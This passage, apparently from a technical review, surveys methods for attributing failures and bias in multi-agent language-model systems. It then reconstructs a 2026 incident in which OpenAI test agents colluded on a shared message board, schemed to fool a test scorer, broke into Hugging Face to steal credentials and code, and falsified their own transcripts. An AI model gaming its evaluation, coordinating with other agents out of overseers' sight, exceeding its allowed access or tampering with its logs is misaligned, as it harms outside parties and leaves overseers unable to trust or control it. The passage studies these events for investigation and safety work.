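The same study looked inside seven small open-weight models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which do badly when asked directly. Zheng and colleagues wanted to know whether these models lack the information needed to find the error or just fail to use it in their answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations:

1. Run the model on each transcript and save its activations, x, at the last token of every step.
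2. In the training transcripts, label the failing step 1 and all the others 0. Rescale x and fit a score, w · x + b, that is high for the failing steps and low for the rest.
3. On a new transcript, score every step and choose the highest.

On the generated runs, the best of three ways of asking Qwen 7B found the right step 14.3% of the time. The probe found it 47.6% of the time, close to the result for Opus 5. On the Magentic-One runs, the best way of asking found it 7.1% of the time and the probe 28.6%. The probe did better than every way of asking for all seven models, on both types of run. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

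The comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled transcripts while the models answered without any examples. A probe can pick up patterns in the labels that have no bearing on whether a step is wrong, such as where in a run the failing step tends to come or which agent tends to make it. These patterns can be very strong. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right for 67% to 96% of the failures in their data.

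Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found another example in Who&When Pro, a later benchmark in which researchers planted the errors. They trained a word-counting classifier that sees the reasoning from only one step at a time, so it can't compare a step with earlier ones. In the two systems whose agents recorded their reasoning, it still found 95% and 100% of the errors. On the system where it found every error, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found between 56% and 59%. Small models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels also scored nearly 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. The models had learned that the reasoning stopped at the error, an unintended result of how the errors were planted.

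The errors in Who&When arose naturally, so their wording and position may offer fewer clues. But Zheng and colleagues don't compare their probe with a classifier that sees only words or positions, so we can't tell how much of its score reflects an ability to recognise errors. They also trained probes at two places in every layer and don't say how they chose which one to report. If they picked the one with the best test score, luck would have raised that score, particularly with only 28 transcripts.

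Their second experiment, grafting, changes the model's own answer. They first used the labelled transcripts to find attention heads that concentrate on the failing step. They also looked for the heads that contribute most to the step number the model writes. For a new transcript, the program chooses a step by a vote among up to five heads from the first group, then adjusts the second group to make the model more likely to write that step's number. Step accuracy was higher than with the best way of asking in all 14 combinations of model and type of run. For Qwen 7B on the generated runs, for example, it rose from 14.3% to 30.2%.

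This shows that a few existing parts of a model carry a useful signal that its answer normally doesn't reflect, though the heads could also be responding to position. Agent accuracy fell in three of the 14 combinations, including Qwen 7B on the Magentic-One runs, where it halved from 64.3% to 32.1%. Grafting also requires access to a model's internals, so only Anthropic or OpenAI could try it on the models in the table above.

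### What the transcripts leave out

Chen and colleagues argue that Who&When makes the task harder than it is for a real developer, because its transcripts contain only what each agent wrote and not what it received. In the loan example, such a transcript would show that agent 3 approved the refusal without correcting the income. If the pipeline had given agent 3 the payslip, agent 3 failed to check the income against it. If the pipeline had passed on only agent 2's summary, agent 3 could not have checked the income, and the fault lies in the pipeline's design. The outputs would look the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 Who&When cases and judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone.

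Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark with fuller records, by placing a program between the agents and the language model to copy every request and response. It has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, the last of which is a single agent that repairs software. The record of each step includes the agent's instructions, the messages it could see and the results of its tools. The benchmark also describes each system as a whole, including its code. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of these records and measured how well GPT-4o could find the mistake with the rest. GPT-4o could open individual steps as needed, and it had the correct answer to the agents' task.

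| What the model could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

This is good evidence that the inputs matter, because the runs and labels stayed the same and only the record changed. The annotators had read the full records, so some of their labels probably depend on details missing from the model's version. But an investigator with an incomplete transcript has the same problem. In one configuration, the researchers let the program rerun a few steps to check its guesses, which added three more points to step accuracy.

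Missing inputs can't explain most of the errors, however. GPT-4o still named the wrong step 70% of the time with the full record. On Who&When, a reader who missed only the 21% of cases that are unclear would still get 79% right, about twice the best step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs. Mistakes that take effect late seem to be a bigger obstacle. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 52% when the failing step came in the last third of the run and 8% when it came in the first third. A bad plan at the start may look reasonable until a search based on it fails much later.

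The results also contradict the earlier advice on how to ask. On TraceElephant, step accuracy was 28% when the model read everything at once and 17% when it went step by step. Chen and colleagues suggest that TraceElephant's longer records overload a model that has to reread them at every step. The best method on one benchmark may not be the best for another system.

Full records can expose private information, because they contain whatever users typed and whatever files the agents opened. TraceElephant mostly avoids this problem by using public test questions, but if the bank kept full records, it would be storing a copy of the applicant's payslip for every agent that read it.

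### Several defensible answers

Kim and colleagues (2026) object to the labels themselves in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They argue that many failures have several defensible causes, and that a benchmark that accepts only one answer marks other reasonable answers as wrong. For example, if a team of agents answers a question by writing code when it could have searched the web, one expert may see the choice to write code as the mistake, while another accepts that choice and blames a later bug.

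MP-Bench has 289 transcripts from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One. Three experts independently read every transcript and marked each step as correct or incorrect, which took about 346 hours in total. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as incorrect, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%.

MP-Bench turns these votes into a ranking and compares it with a ranking from a model. The model answers three times, and its steps rank by how many of the answers include them. The comparison uses a standard score for search engines, nDCG. In its simpler form, it adds up

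votes / log₂(rank + 1)

over the steps the model lists, then divides by the total for the ideal order. Suppose three experts marked step A, two marked B and one marked C. The ideal order, A, B, C, gives 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76. A model that answers B, A, C gets 2 + 1.89 + 0.5 = 4.39, for a score of 0.92. If the key accepted only A, a model that named B would get nothing.

When the top five steps are counted, the best model on the Magentic-One runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.58, compared with 0.24 for a random ranking. On the CaptainAgent runs, GPT-5.1 scored 0.81, compared with 0.42 for a random ranking. In and colleagues conclude that the models did poorly on Who&When because of its single-answer key, not because they lacked ability.

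They are probably right that the key is too strict, but their evidence doesn't support the whole conclusion. Their experts had to mark every incorrect action, while the task in Who&When is to find the one that decided the outcome. Two readers could list very different numbers of small mistakes and still agree on the decisive one. The 56.1% therefore partly reflects differences in how strict the experts were. Chen and colleagues asked for a single step, as in Who&When, and found much better agreement, though it was still far from perfect.

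Nor did In and colleagues score the same answers under both answer keys, so they can't say how much of the apparent improvement comes from changing the key. A ranking that gives partial credit will produce higher scores regardless of the models' ability. Since 2025, scores on Who&When have also risen several times over under the old key, so a good part of the original failure must have been due to the models.

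The definitions support their objection better than the vote counts do. Chen and colleagues look for the step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error, they count the run as recoverable until that agent misses it. Suppose the bank had told agent 3 to check the income against the payslip. Under TraceElephant's rule, the correct answer would then be agent 3 instead of agent 1, so a model that gave either answer would be wrong on one of the two benchmarks.

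It therefore makes sense for a developer to ask for a shortlist of suspect steps, correct each one and run the system again. In MP-Bench, one answer from each of three different models matched the experts better than three answers from the best single model.

Some failures may have no decisive error. Naagarajan and Streif reran failed customer-service tasks to find the action that had made the goal unreachable, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. But Who&When's guideline required annotators to choose one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, and the all-at-once prompt gives the model the same instruction.

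## Rerunning a pipeline to find which agent caused an error or a bias

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated the process of correcting suspect steps and rerunning the system. They are not the group that built Who&When, the benchmark of hand-labelled failures. They used reruns instead of annotators to label the mistake in more than 2,000 failed runs, then trained a small model on those runs to find mistakes by reading a run, without repeating it.

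### Correcting failed runs and breaking successful ones

They ran six multi-agent systems on tasks in coding, mathematics and general research, and separated the failures from the successes. For each failed run, their program did the following:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the transcript, any error messages and the correct answer to the task.
2. Starting with the first step, it wrote a corrected version that changed as little as possible and didn't give away the whole solution.
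3. The system carried on from the corrected step to the end.
4. If the run now succeeded, the program labelled that step as the decisive error and stopped. Otherwise it put the original step back and tried the next one.

In the refused loan example, the program would change agent 1's "monthly income" to "fortnightly income" and let agents 2 and 3 continue. If the bank then approved the loan, agent 1's step would get the label.

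For successful runs, the program instead had DeepSeek-R1 corrupt a randomly chosen step and let the system carry on from there. If the run then failed, the program labeled the corrupted step as the error.

The published algorithm reruns each change only once, which is a serious weakness because language models behave differently from run to run. Suppose a failed run has a 20% chance of succeeding on a second attempt even if the correction is useless. After five useless corrections, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one rerun has succeeded, and the program labels the step corrected in that rerun as the error. Because the program starts at the beginning and stops at the first success, these false labels come too early in the run. A harmless corruption can likewise be labeled as the cause of a failure that happened by chance. DeepSeek-R1 also has access to the right answer, and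 even a partial hint in an early step could rescue a run whose real mistake came later.

### Training a small model on the labels

The trained model, AgenTracer-8B, started as Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained it with a version of GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in Nautiyal's experiment. For each transcript, the model wrote eight answers, each naming an agent and a step. An answer in the wrong format earned nothing. Otherwise,

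reward = ½ · (1 if the agent is right, 0 if not) + ½ · exp(−d²/2)

where d is the number of steps between the answer and the label. A perfect answer earns 1. The right agent with a step one place off earns 0.80, and two places off earns 0.57, so the model can learn from near misses.

On Who&When, without access to the tasks' correct answers, this training raised step accuracy from 5.6% to 37.3% on the generated systems and from 3.5% to 20.7% on Magentic-One. This large improvement suggests that many of the automatic labels were good enough to learn from. The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that AgenTracer-8B beats much larger models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher on the generated systems, at 38.8%, and its 19.0% on Magentic-One was only one transcript out of 58 behind AgenTracer-8B. The 2026 models in Zheng and colleagues' tests do better than either model.

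In one published example, a team of agents had to find the region where a company sold the most infant formula in early 2024, and wrongly answered "North". The untrained Qwen3-8B attributed the mistake to a code error at step 6. AgenTracer-8B traced it to step 2, where the web agent had fetched a file with the wrong date, although the wrong date became apparent only at step 11.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the model's diagnoses to systems that had failed and let them retry for three rounds. Performance rose by between 4.8% and 14.2%, depending on the system and the tasks. Two older methods, in which GPT-4.1 criticised the failed attempts, did much worse over the same number of rounds, so the gains probably didn't come only from retrying.

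AgenTracer was less accurate in an independent test. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested it on transcripts from AgenTracer's own dataset and measured a step accuracy of 7.1% for coding, 42.9% for mathematics and 23.5% for general tasks, compared with the original figures of 18.9%, 57.6% and about 36%. The two teams may have tested different transcripts. ASCon's own method, a network that scores each step using the surrounding steps as context, found the right step 63.3% of the time overall, compared with 22.4% for AgenTracer. Some of that lead could come from learning how DeepSeek-R1 words the errors it inserts, since Xu and Gao found similar wording clues in another benchmark with planted errors.

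### Comparing failed and successful reruns

An investigator can also rerun the same task many times without changing anything, and look for actions that are common in failed runs and rare in successful ones. Software engineers use this method, called spectrum analysis, to find faulty lines of code. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to agents.

One task was to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. The agents searched the web with a poor description, got the wrong results, and later repeated the mistake. A language model that read the transcript attributed the failure to a different step, which contained the words "Error" and "file not found". The reruns pointed to the search, because failed runs often included the poor search and successful ones usually included a better one.

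Their program, FAMAS, reruns a failed task 20 times. A language model divides each record into actions and groups the ones that mean the same thing. If F runs failed, and an action occurs in f of the failed runs and s of the successful ones, its basic score is

½ · [f/F + f/(f + s)]

Suppose 12 of the 21 runs failed, counting the original. If the poor search occurs in 10 failed runs and one successful run, it scores ½ · (10/12 + 10/11) = 0.87. Writing a plan occurs in all 21 runs and scores ½ · (12/12 + 12/21) = 0.79, so the search ranks higher.

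FAMAS then multiplies this score by several factors, one of which rewards actions repeated in the original failed run. That factor is 1 for an action that occurs once and 7.6 for one that occurs twice under the published settings, so repetition can easily outweigh the comparison with other runs. Repetition seems to be a useful clue in long transcripts. Step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs was 41.4%, compared with 24.1% for the basic score alone.

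Analysing a failure took 105 minutes on average. The program also needs the correct answer to tell which reruns succeeded. If every rerun fails, the highest basic scores go to actions that occur in every run, such as writing the plan. The method also can't separate causes from symptoms. If the agents' apology for finding nothing appears in every failed run and in no successful one, it gets a perfect basic score of 1.

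### Tracing an error through the transcript

Several methods try to separate causes from symptoms by working out which agents relied on which. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a graph of the dependencies in the log. Agent 2 depends on agent 1's income figure, so an arrow runs from agent 2 to agent 1. The method reverses the arrow because agent 1's poor performance causes agent 2 to perform poorly. The reversed arrows show which way an error could have travelled, but not whether it did. The method combines this graph with a Shapley value for each agent, which measures how much the agent contributes to the system's performance, and uses a separate causal analysis to find the step that caused the failure.

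*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks how an error moves through a run. A language model finds the step where the failure becomes visible and traces the information back to its sources. It then reads forward, marking where an error enters, spreads, changes or disappears. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an attempt that isn't working. Each search produces up to two suspects, and the model judges which repair would have made the run succeed. On the loan file, it could trace the income figure from the refusal letter through agent 2's score to agent 1, and treat agent 2 as passing on the error.

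Both searches improve step accuracy on the generated systems, which was 50.0% with both, 33.3% without the search for loops and 13.5% without the search for spreading errors. But the method never reruns anything, so its "counterfactual verification" is a language model's prediction of what a repair would have done. It also has built-in rules about which agent to blame, for example when one agent writes a plan and another carries it out. Such rules can make its answers agree more with the annotators' without making it better at finding causes.

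*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the transcript before giving it to a language model. It trains a neural network, DuoTrace, to compress and reconstruct the steps of successful runs, so the steps that DuoTrace reconstructs badly are unusual ones. DuoTrace selects the most unusual fifth of a failed run's steps, adds the steps directly connected to them, and passes these to the language model. The labelled step was in that fifth for 91% of the Magentic-One runs and 98% of the generated ones. Adding DuoTrace to six existing methods raised their step accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average. One of those methods, CORRECT, reached 50.0% across the whole benchmark with DuoTrace added.

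The paper says that an unusual step isn't necessarily the cause. A fortnightly wage labelled "monthly" looks normal, so DuoTrace might discard the step that led to the refusal.

The table compares the methods on Who&When. The figures for Ma and colleagues' method are those that the DuoTrace paper lists.

| Method | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
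|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| Spectrum analysis, with the correct answer | 55.6% | 23.8% | 62.1% | 41.4% |
| Causal graph and Shapley values | 48.4% | 36.5% | 56.9% | 17.2% |
| Error propagation | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT | 72.2% | 58.7% | 72.4% | 31.0% |

The methods use different language models, and only spectrum analysis reruns the failed task. All the scores measure agreement with the benchmark's human labels, so a method that found the true cause by rerunning every suspect step would score lower wherever those labels were wrong.

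### Two errors in one loan file

Even perfect reruns don't show how to divide the blame. In the refused loan example, correcting either agent 1's misreading of the income or agent 3's failure to notice it would have prevented the refusal.

In a second file, agent 1 misreads the income and agent 2 attaches another customer's unpaid debt. The bank would refuse the loan for either reason, so correcting only one error would not change the decision.

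| Errors corrected | First file (agents 1 and 3) | Second file (agents 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Refused | Refused |
| Agent 1's only | Approved | Refused |
| The other agent's only | Approved | Refused |
| Both | Approved | Approved |

The "earliest error" rule identifies only agent 1 as the cause in the first file. A test that corrects one agent at a time finds no cause in the second. AgenTracer's program would try every step, get a refusal each time and leave the run unlabeled, so AgenTracer's training data probably contain few failures of this kind.

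Shapley values, which average what each correction adds over all possible orders, give each agent half the blame in both files. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the correction made first in the first file adds 1 and the other adds 0. In the second file, the reverse is true. Each agent's correction comes first in one of the two orders, so its share is (1 + 0)/2 = ½ in both files.

Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide the blame, but they don't show how many agents a developer needs to repair. The table shows that repairing one agent would have been enough for the first file, while the second needed both repairs.

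A pipeline with many agents, like a credit score with many features, has too many combinations to test them all, so *MACIE* (2025) estimates the Shapley values from a random sample of those combinations.

Sometimes no agent is at fault. If a database returned a corrupted payment record, agent 2 could score the applicant correctly on the data it received and still cause a wrongful refusal. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) criticises three earlier methods for changing only the agents' steps, and includes faults in the surrounding infrastructure among the possible causes of a financial agent's losses. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 runs from five systems for testing such cases, covering ten kinds of fault, such as slow tools and corrupted tool outputs. It matches faulty runs with fault-free runs on the same input.

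### Allowing for chance

The loan tables assume that each correction always has the same result. With language models, an investigator has to compare approval rates instead. Suppose the bank reruns a file 20 times from agent 1's step without correcting anything and gets 6 approvals, then reruns it 20 times with the right income and gets 18. The rise from 30% to 90% is very unlikely to be luck. Reliably telling 30% from 40% would take about 350 reruns of each kind.

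The uncorrected reruns are needed because restarting from an early step also reruns every later agent, and one of them may do better by chance. Without them, that improvement could be wrongly credited to the early correction. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a program that has an agent repeat a step under the same conditions and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. The program has a rule to account for the effect of rerunning later steps, and it estimates Shapley values for steps that interact. The evidence for its accuracy comes from artificial cases with known causes.

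### Dividing a bias between agents

A pipeline's bias, like hidden discrimination in a credit score, shows only across many decisions. Suppose the bank's pipeline approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another. To find the source of this 15-percentage-point gap, the bank reruns the same applications with agent 1 replaced, with agent 2 replaced, and with both replaced.

| Agents replaced | Reduction in the gap | Remaining gap |
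|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 15 points |
| Agent 1 | 3 | 12 points |
| Agent 2 | 7 | 8 points |
| Both | 13 | 2 points |

Replacing each agent separately removes a total of 10 points, but replacing both together removes 13. The other 3 points come from an interaction between the agents. For example, agent 1 may misread irregular wages, agent 2 may penalise gaps in employment, and either may be enough for a refusal. If both problems are more common in the second group, some of its applicants benefit only when the bank replaces both agents, as in the second loan file.

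The Shapley values are

agent 1: [3 + (13 − 7)] / 2 = 4.5 points

agent 2: [7 + (13 − 3)] / 2 = 8.5 points

Together they account for the 13 points, with the interaction split equally. The remaining 2 points may come from agent 3, from the bank's records or from real differences in the applicants' finances. The calculation doesn't measure how much of the original gap was unfair.

The shares also depend on what replaces the agents. If the new agent 2 has a bias of its own, the old one will look less harmful than it was. *Agents that Matter* (2026) found that removing agents altogether gives most of the credit to those the system can't run without, such as the one that coordinates the rest. Asking a language model what would happen without the agents didn't reproduce the results of removing them. In a medical system, some agents that made diagnoses more accurate also lowered the system's ethics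 scores. A bank could face the same conflict if the agent responsible for most of the gap also best predicts who will repay.

Measuring small gaps takes a lot of data. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, which is larger than the effect of replacing agent 1. Running the same applications through every version of the pipeline makes the comparison more precise, because differences between applicants no longer affect it.

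### Biased decisions from agents that look fair

A pipeline can be biased even if each agent in it passes a fairness test on its own and the agents never exchange messages. Suppose two agents check each loan application, and the bank lends only if both approve. Each agent approves 80% of group A and 80% of group B. In group A, both agents reject the same 20% of people, so 80% get a loan. In group B, each agent rejects a different 20%, so only 60% get one. The pipeline has a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups, and replacing either agent with one that approves everybody would remove it.

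It is less clear whether this happens in practice. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of three language models on two standard datasets. One is used to predict whether a German bank's customer is a high credit risk, and the other whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The models discussed each case until they agreed, for up to five rounds. The researchers, most of them at a Visa laboratory, built 8 teams for the credit data and 12 for the income data, and compared each team with its members working alone.

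Their main measure of bias was the difference in accuracy for men and for women. This differs from a gap in approvals, since a bank could be equally accurate for both sexes and still approve far more men. The table shows results for three teams on the income data, under two ways of organising the discussion.

| Team | Members alone | Together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
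| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

The first team was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any of its own. Across all the teams, the median change in bias was a fall of 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. But a few comparisons showed large increases, with the accuracy gap rising by 38% and 45% at the 95th percentile. Madigan and colleagues conclude that a bank can't predict how a team will behave by testing only its members, and must test the whole system.

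The advice is sound, as the example with two checks shows, but the experiment is weak evidence for a bias that arises only in groups. The members of the first team didn't look fair even alone, with gaps of about 11 percentage points. The income test used only 488 people. If about a third of them were women, different results for three or four women would move the gap from 11.5 to 13.6 percentage points, and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. In the published prompts, models working alone also had to answer without giving reasons, while models in a discussion had to give them. Some of the change may come from writing out reasons rather than from the discussion.

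The largest increases, of about tenfold, are measured against a single team member and can result from that member's very low starting value. On another measure, the gap in precision, Grok 4 scored 0.023 alone and 0.256 in one of its team's discussions, but GPT-4.1, in the same team, already scored 0.153 alone.

Madigan and colleagues cite an experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) that comes closer to showing that neutral agents can produce bias together. Groups of agents developed a shared preference for one option, although the individual agents had shown none. But the options were social conventions, so the experiment didn't test whether the agents treated groups of people differently.

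Chance is easy to mistake for bias in such tests. *AgentFairBench* (Kapoor, 2026) measures disparities in agents that make hiring, lending and medical triage decisions. An earlier draft compared the spread of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two runs of the same test. If the scores vary only by chance and follow a normal distribution, the spread should be about 2.2 times as large as the difference, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers usually lie further apart than two random numbers do. The measured ratio was about 2.4, which Kapoor first interpreted as substantial disparity. Kapoor later corrected the mistake, and the new method detected a large bias planted to test it.

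## Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody has rerun this attack the way the bank can repeatedly rerun its three agents. The agents worked for days and responded to one another throughout, so investigators had to reconstruct the attack from the records it left. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe that work in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

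### The incident and the first match

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a known flaw in a program. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, and many of them had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. From 8 July, about 1,200 of the agents found one another through shared software. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, many about ways to cheat on the test. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of these agents helped break into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials, internal data and private code.

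Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains how the two companies connected their evidence on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after detecting the theft, and its investigation had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. Three such matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, but they identify only the company, not which of its agents did what.

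### Matching messages to agents

The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had a copy of the agents' main message board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They eventually also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

Any agent could post messages under any name, and one reported that it had accidentally posted as another. To establish who wrote a message, the investigators traced it back to the action in the transcripts that produced it. With the final set of transcripts, they could do this for virtually any message, and they found that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout.

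The earlier transcripts were much less complete. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages, found that 15 concerned the attack, and traced only 3 of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25%. Allowing for missed matches, the transcripts probably held about 30% of the relevant activity. An account based on them could have been detailed and convincing but left out most of the attack.

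For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main board between 7 and 13 July. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and had an AI agent look for their authors. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and connected six more to an agent but not to an action, mostly because part of the transcript was missing. It could not trace the last one. Two of the six came from an agent that later mentioned in its reasoning messages it had written but did not remember sending.

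Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 messages supports slightly weaker claims. Of these, 99 were traced to an agent, so the true share could be as low as about 95%. Only 93 matched exactly, so the true rate of exact matches could be from about 86% to 97%.

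The check also starts from the board, so it can't reveal messages that agents sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same software. Wijk and colleagues consider this estimate plausible but did not examine it carefully.

### Reconstructing the time of each action

To find out which agent did something first, the investigators needed to know when each action happened, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They looked for places where an agent had seen the current time, for example in the output of a command, and spaced the entries between two such places evenly in time. If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 40 and 10:20 at entry 60, entry 50 would be assigned 10:10, even if one slow command took most of the twenty minutes.

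They tested the method by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covers stretches where estimating is easy.

OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' figures were right to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the other ten, which fell between those actions. This is accurate enough for a timeline of the attack, but not for deciding which of two agents made a discovery first if they made it minutes apart.

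### What the agents did

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. About 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that a few ran on other models.

One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted the part in brackets), sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, though its share fell from nearly 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Because the sample was so small, the true share of agents could be from about 15% to 50%. PHASEONE[big] clearly had a lot of influence on the projects to fool the test's scorer, but it was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face.

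Several agents contributed essential steps to the attack. One asked the others to look for Hugging Face credentials. Another found some, and the next day discovered a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. A third reproduced that discovery and posted it on the board, and a fourth gained deeper access and began to direct the rest. OpenAI's report, however, attributes the main chain of compromise to "an instance" of the internal model. That phrase may be loose, since the report's timeline also describes separate agents building on one another's results.

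The transcripts also changed the explanation of the agents' motive, which early accounts had described as stealing the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. For about 60, the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they say the two main motives were often hard to separate.

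### Whether one agent was at fault

The attack may not have depended on any single error, because correcting any one agent would probably have made little difference. Other agents had set up an earlier message board about five hours before the board that became dominant. On 9 July, two agents independently gained the same unauthorised access to the machine they ran on, and agents quickly reproduced one another's discoveries. As in the loan file with two errors that were each sufficient, if we tested the effect of removing one agent at a time, we might conclude that none of them mattered.

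Nobody has run that test. OpenAI deactivated the internal model after the incident and restricted access to it, so the investigators could not query it. A faithful rerun would also need hundreds of agents and a copy of Hugging Face's systems, and the agents could easily act differently by chance. Dividing the blame with Shapley values would take many such reruns.

It is more practical to examine the conditions that all the agents shared. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test have never been solved by any model, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. It also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason for longer. Neither finding establishes a cause on its own, because an agent with an impossible task also tends to work for longer, which gives it more time to find the board.

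OpenAI ran a counterfactual test of one condition. It gave a model the instructions and surrounding software from its products, instead of the simpler ones it uses to test research models. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, but they are better evidence about a cause than the transcripts, because OpenAI changed the condition and measured the effect.

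OpenAI's decisions also helped cause the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI paused its cyber evaluations, made some repairs, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Its report says that the incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages. Keeping the evaluations paused would have prevented the attack, regardless of which agents would have led it. Unlike an agent, OpenAI can also answer for the decision to resume them. Whether European reporting duties applied is a separate legal question.

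### Transcripts that the agents had altered

Tracing an action through a transcript depends on the transcript being accurate. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their own actions. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the transcripts and reject answers obtained in a forbidden way, though OpenAI was not running any such check.

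All the alterations the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". But 96 is a minimum, because the search missed at least one agent that had altered its transcript, and a more skilful alteration would be harder to find. Wijk and colleagues doubt that there were any large alterations, partly because they would have expected to see attempts of intermediate skill as well. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on searches that are known to miss some alterations.

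The investigators could also compare the agents' reasoning with their recorded actions. A search found no evidence that agents planned to falsify their reasoning, and the preparations for altering a result remained visible in the transcripts. A record of only the commands and their results would have been much easier to corrupt without leaving a trace.

OpenAI's report says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may be describing different runs, or its monitors may use a different record, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

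The copy of the message board may also not be entirely reliable. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages and fail, but they had no transcripts from the last days before OpenAI made the copy.

### Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst

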